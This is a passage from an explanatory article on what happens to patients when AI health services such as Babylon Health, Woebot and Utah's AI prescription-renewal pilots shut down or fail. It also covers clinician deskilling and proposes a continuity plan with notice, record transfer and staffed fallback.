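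British patients fared relatively well because another company, eMed, bought the services. Fierce Healthcare's *Once a 'unicorn,' Babylon Health sells UK business to eMed via bankruptcy* reports that the sale included a service with 700,000 patients, and that the administrators expected it to continue as normal. Early reports said that the sale excluded GP at Hand, Babylon's National Health Service practice. NHS For Sale's *Babylon Health* says that the practice was included and became eMed GP at Hand, and the new name suggests that eMed did take it over.

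GP at Hand's patients were also protected because in England a general practice record normally follows a patient to the next practice. Records from Babylon's private services did not transfer automatically, and it is less clear what happened to its American patients' records. Governments also faced the risk that Babylon would fail. It signed a ten-year agreement with Rwanda in March 2020 and collapsed less than four years later.

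Woebot, a chatbot that taught techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, closed its app on 30 June 2025 after about 1.5 million people had used it. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told STAT that the main reason was the cost and difficulty of obtaining FDA authorisation. Such a service is harder to hand over than a prescription, because a pharmacist can continue a drug from its name and dose, but a therapist cannot quickly use months of chatbot transcripts. A page listing the user's goals, the techniques they had tried and any past suicidal thoughts would be more useful, if the user agreed to share it.

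Doctronic's service could end faster than either of these. Under the original agreement, the company loses its protection from state enforcement as soon as either side receives notice of termination. It then has 30 days to send a final report to the state, but the agreement sets no notice period for patients. A buyer could not take over the renewals without the office's written consent to transfer the permission. The agreement bars Doctronic from selling patients' data, even in anonymous form, but does not specify whether that ban continues after the agreement ends.

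Legion's agreement, signed in mid-March 2026, lasts 12 months, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. Unless Utah extends it, patients who get their antidepressants through the chatbot will need another source in March 2027.

### Can clinicians still take over?

Clinicians can take over only if they can still do the work well. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies but still performed some without it. They compared unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the centres introduced AI with those from the three months after.

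Before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. That is 60 fewer patients with an adenoma found per 1,000 examined without AI, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 105.

Doctors may have come to rely on the highlighting and searched less carefully without it. But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so something else that changed could be the cause. For example, the centres performed many more colonoscopies in the second period, and busier doctors may have found less. Three months is also a short time for the 19 doctors, all of them experienced, to lose a skill. The study did not test whether their detection rates recovered.

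The risk of doctors losing skills is probably smaller for prescription renewals, because most doctors would still prescribe the same drugs to other patients. It may be larger for software that clears normal X-rays. Radiologists would see mainly abnormal images and could lose practice at recognising normal ones, which they would have to do if the software failed. A hospital could have its radiologists read a random 5% of X-rays without AI. This would preserve some practice and show whether their accuracy was falling.

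### A continuity plan

A deployer should write its continuity plan before launch, while it still has money and staff. The law and Utah's agreements already require parts of such a plan.

| Part of the plan | What patients need | What is required now |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Warning at least as long as the longest supply the service issues | Doctronic's original agreement: none for patients. EU: usually six months' notice to authorities and hospitals if withdrawing a device could cause serious harm |
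| Transfer of records | Medication list, unfinished tasks and reasons for recent decisions, sent without being asked | US and EU privacy law: generally a copy within about a month, if the patient asks |
| Bridging prescription | Enough of the drug to reach another prescriber | Utah: pharmacists may supply an emergency refill but do not have to |
| Staffed fallback | Clinicians who can take over at once | Nolla and Expect Fitness: return to full human review after a critical failure |
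| Rehearsal | Proof that the fallback works | US health privacy law: contingency plans for electronic records, but no drill for clinical staff |

The notice a service gives before closing should depend on how long each patient's supply lasts. Suppose a service has 30,000 patients on 90-day supplies, with renewal dates spread evenly. If it closes without warning, about 333 people run out of tablets every day. With 30 days' notice, only a third of patients renew before it closes. With 90 days' notice, every patient returns once, so the service can warn them in person, give them their records and provide a final 90-day supply where that is safe.

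American doctors who abandon a patient without reasonable notice can already be liable for the resulting harm. Doctronic's terms now recognise a physician–patient relationship for Utah renewals, so its named physicians might owe patients a warning before the service ends. It is uncertain whether a single $4 renewal creates a duty that continues after the renewal is complete.

The requirement to return to full human review is the strongest existing rule, because Nolla and Expect Fitness cannot comply without clinicians. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a critical failure triggers an immediate pause in autonomous decisions, and the companies must report it within 24 hours. A rehearsal would show whether they have enough staff. Each company could switch the software off for a morning, measure how long patients wait, and check whether clinicians can find the records they need.

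A company that has run out of money cannot do any of this. Having physicians renew each of the 30,000 prescriptions once, at ten minutes each, would take 5,000 hours and cost $750,000 at $150 an hour. Four $4 renewals per prescription would bring in only $480,000 a year. A regulator could require a deposit before launch, but a company charging so little would struggle to pay it. A fund shared by several companies would be more affordable, as long as they did not all depend on the same foundation model and fail together.
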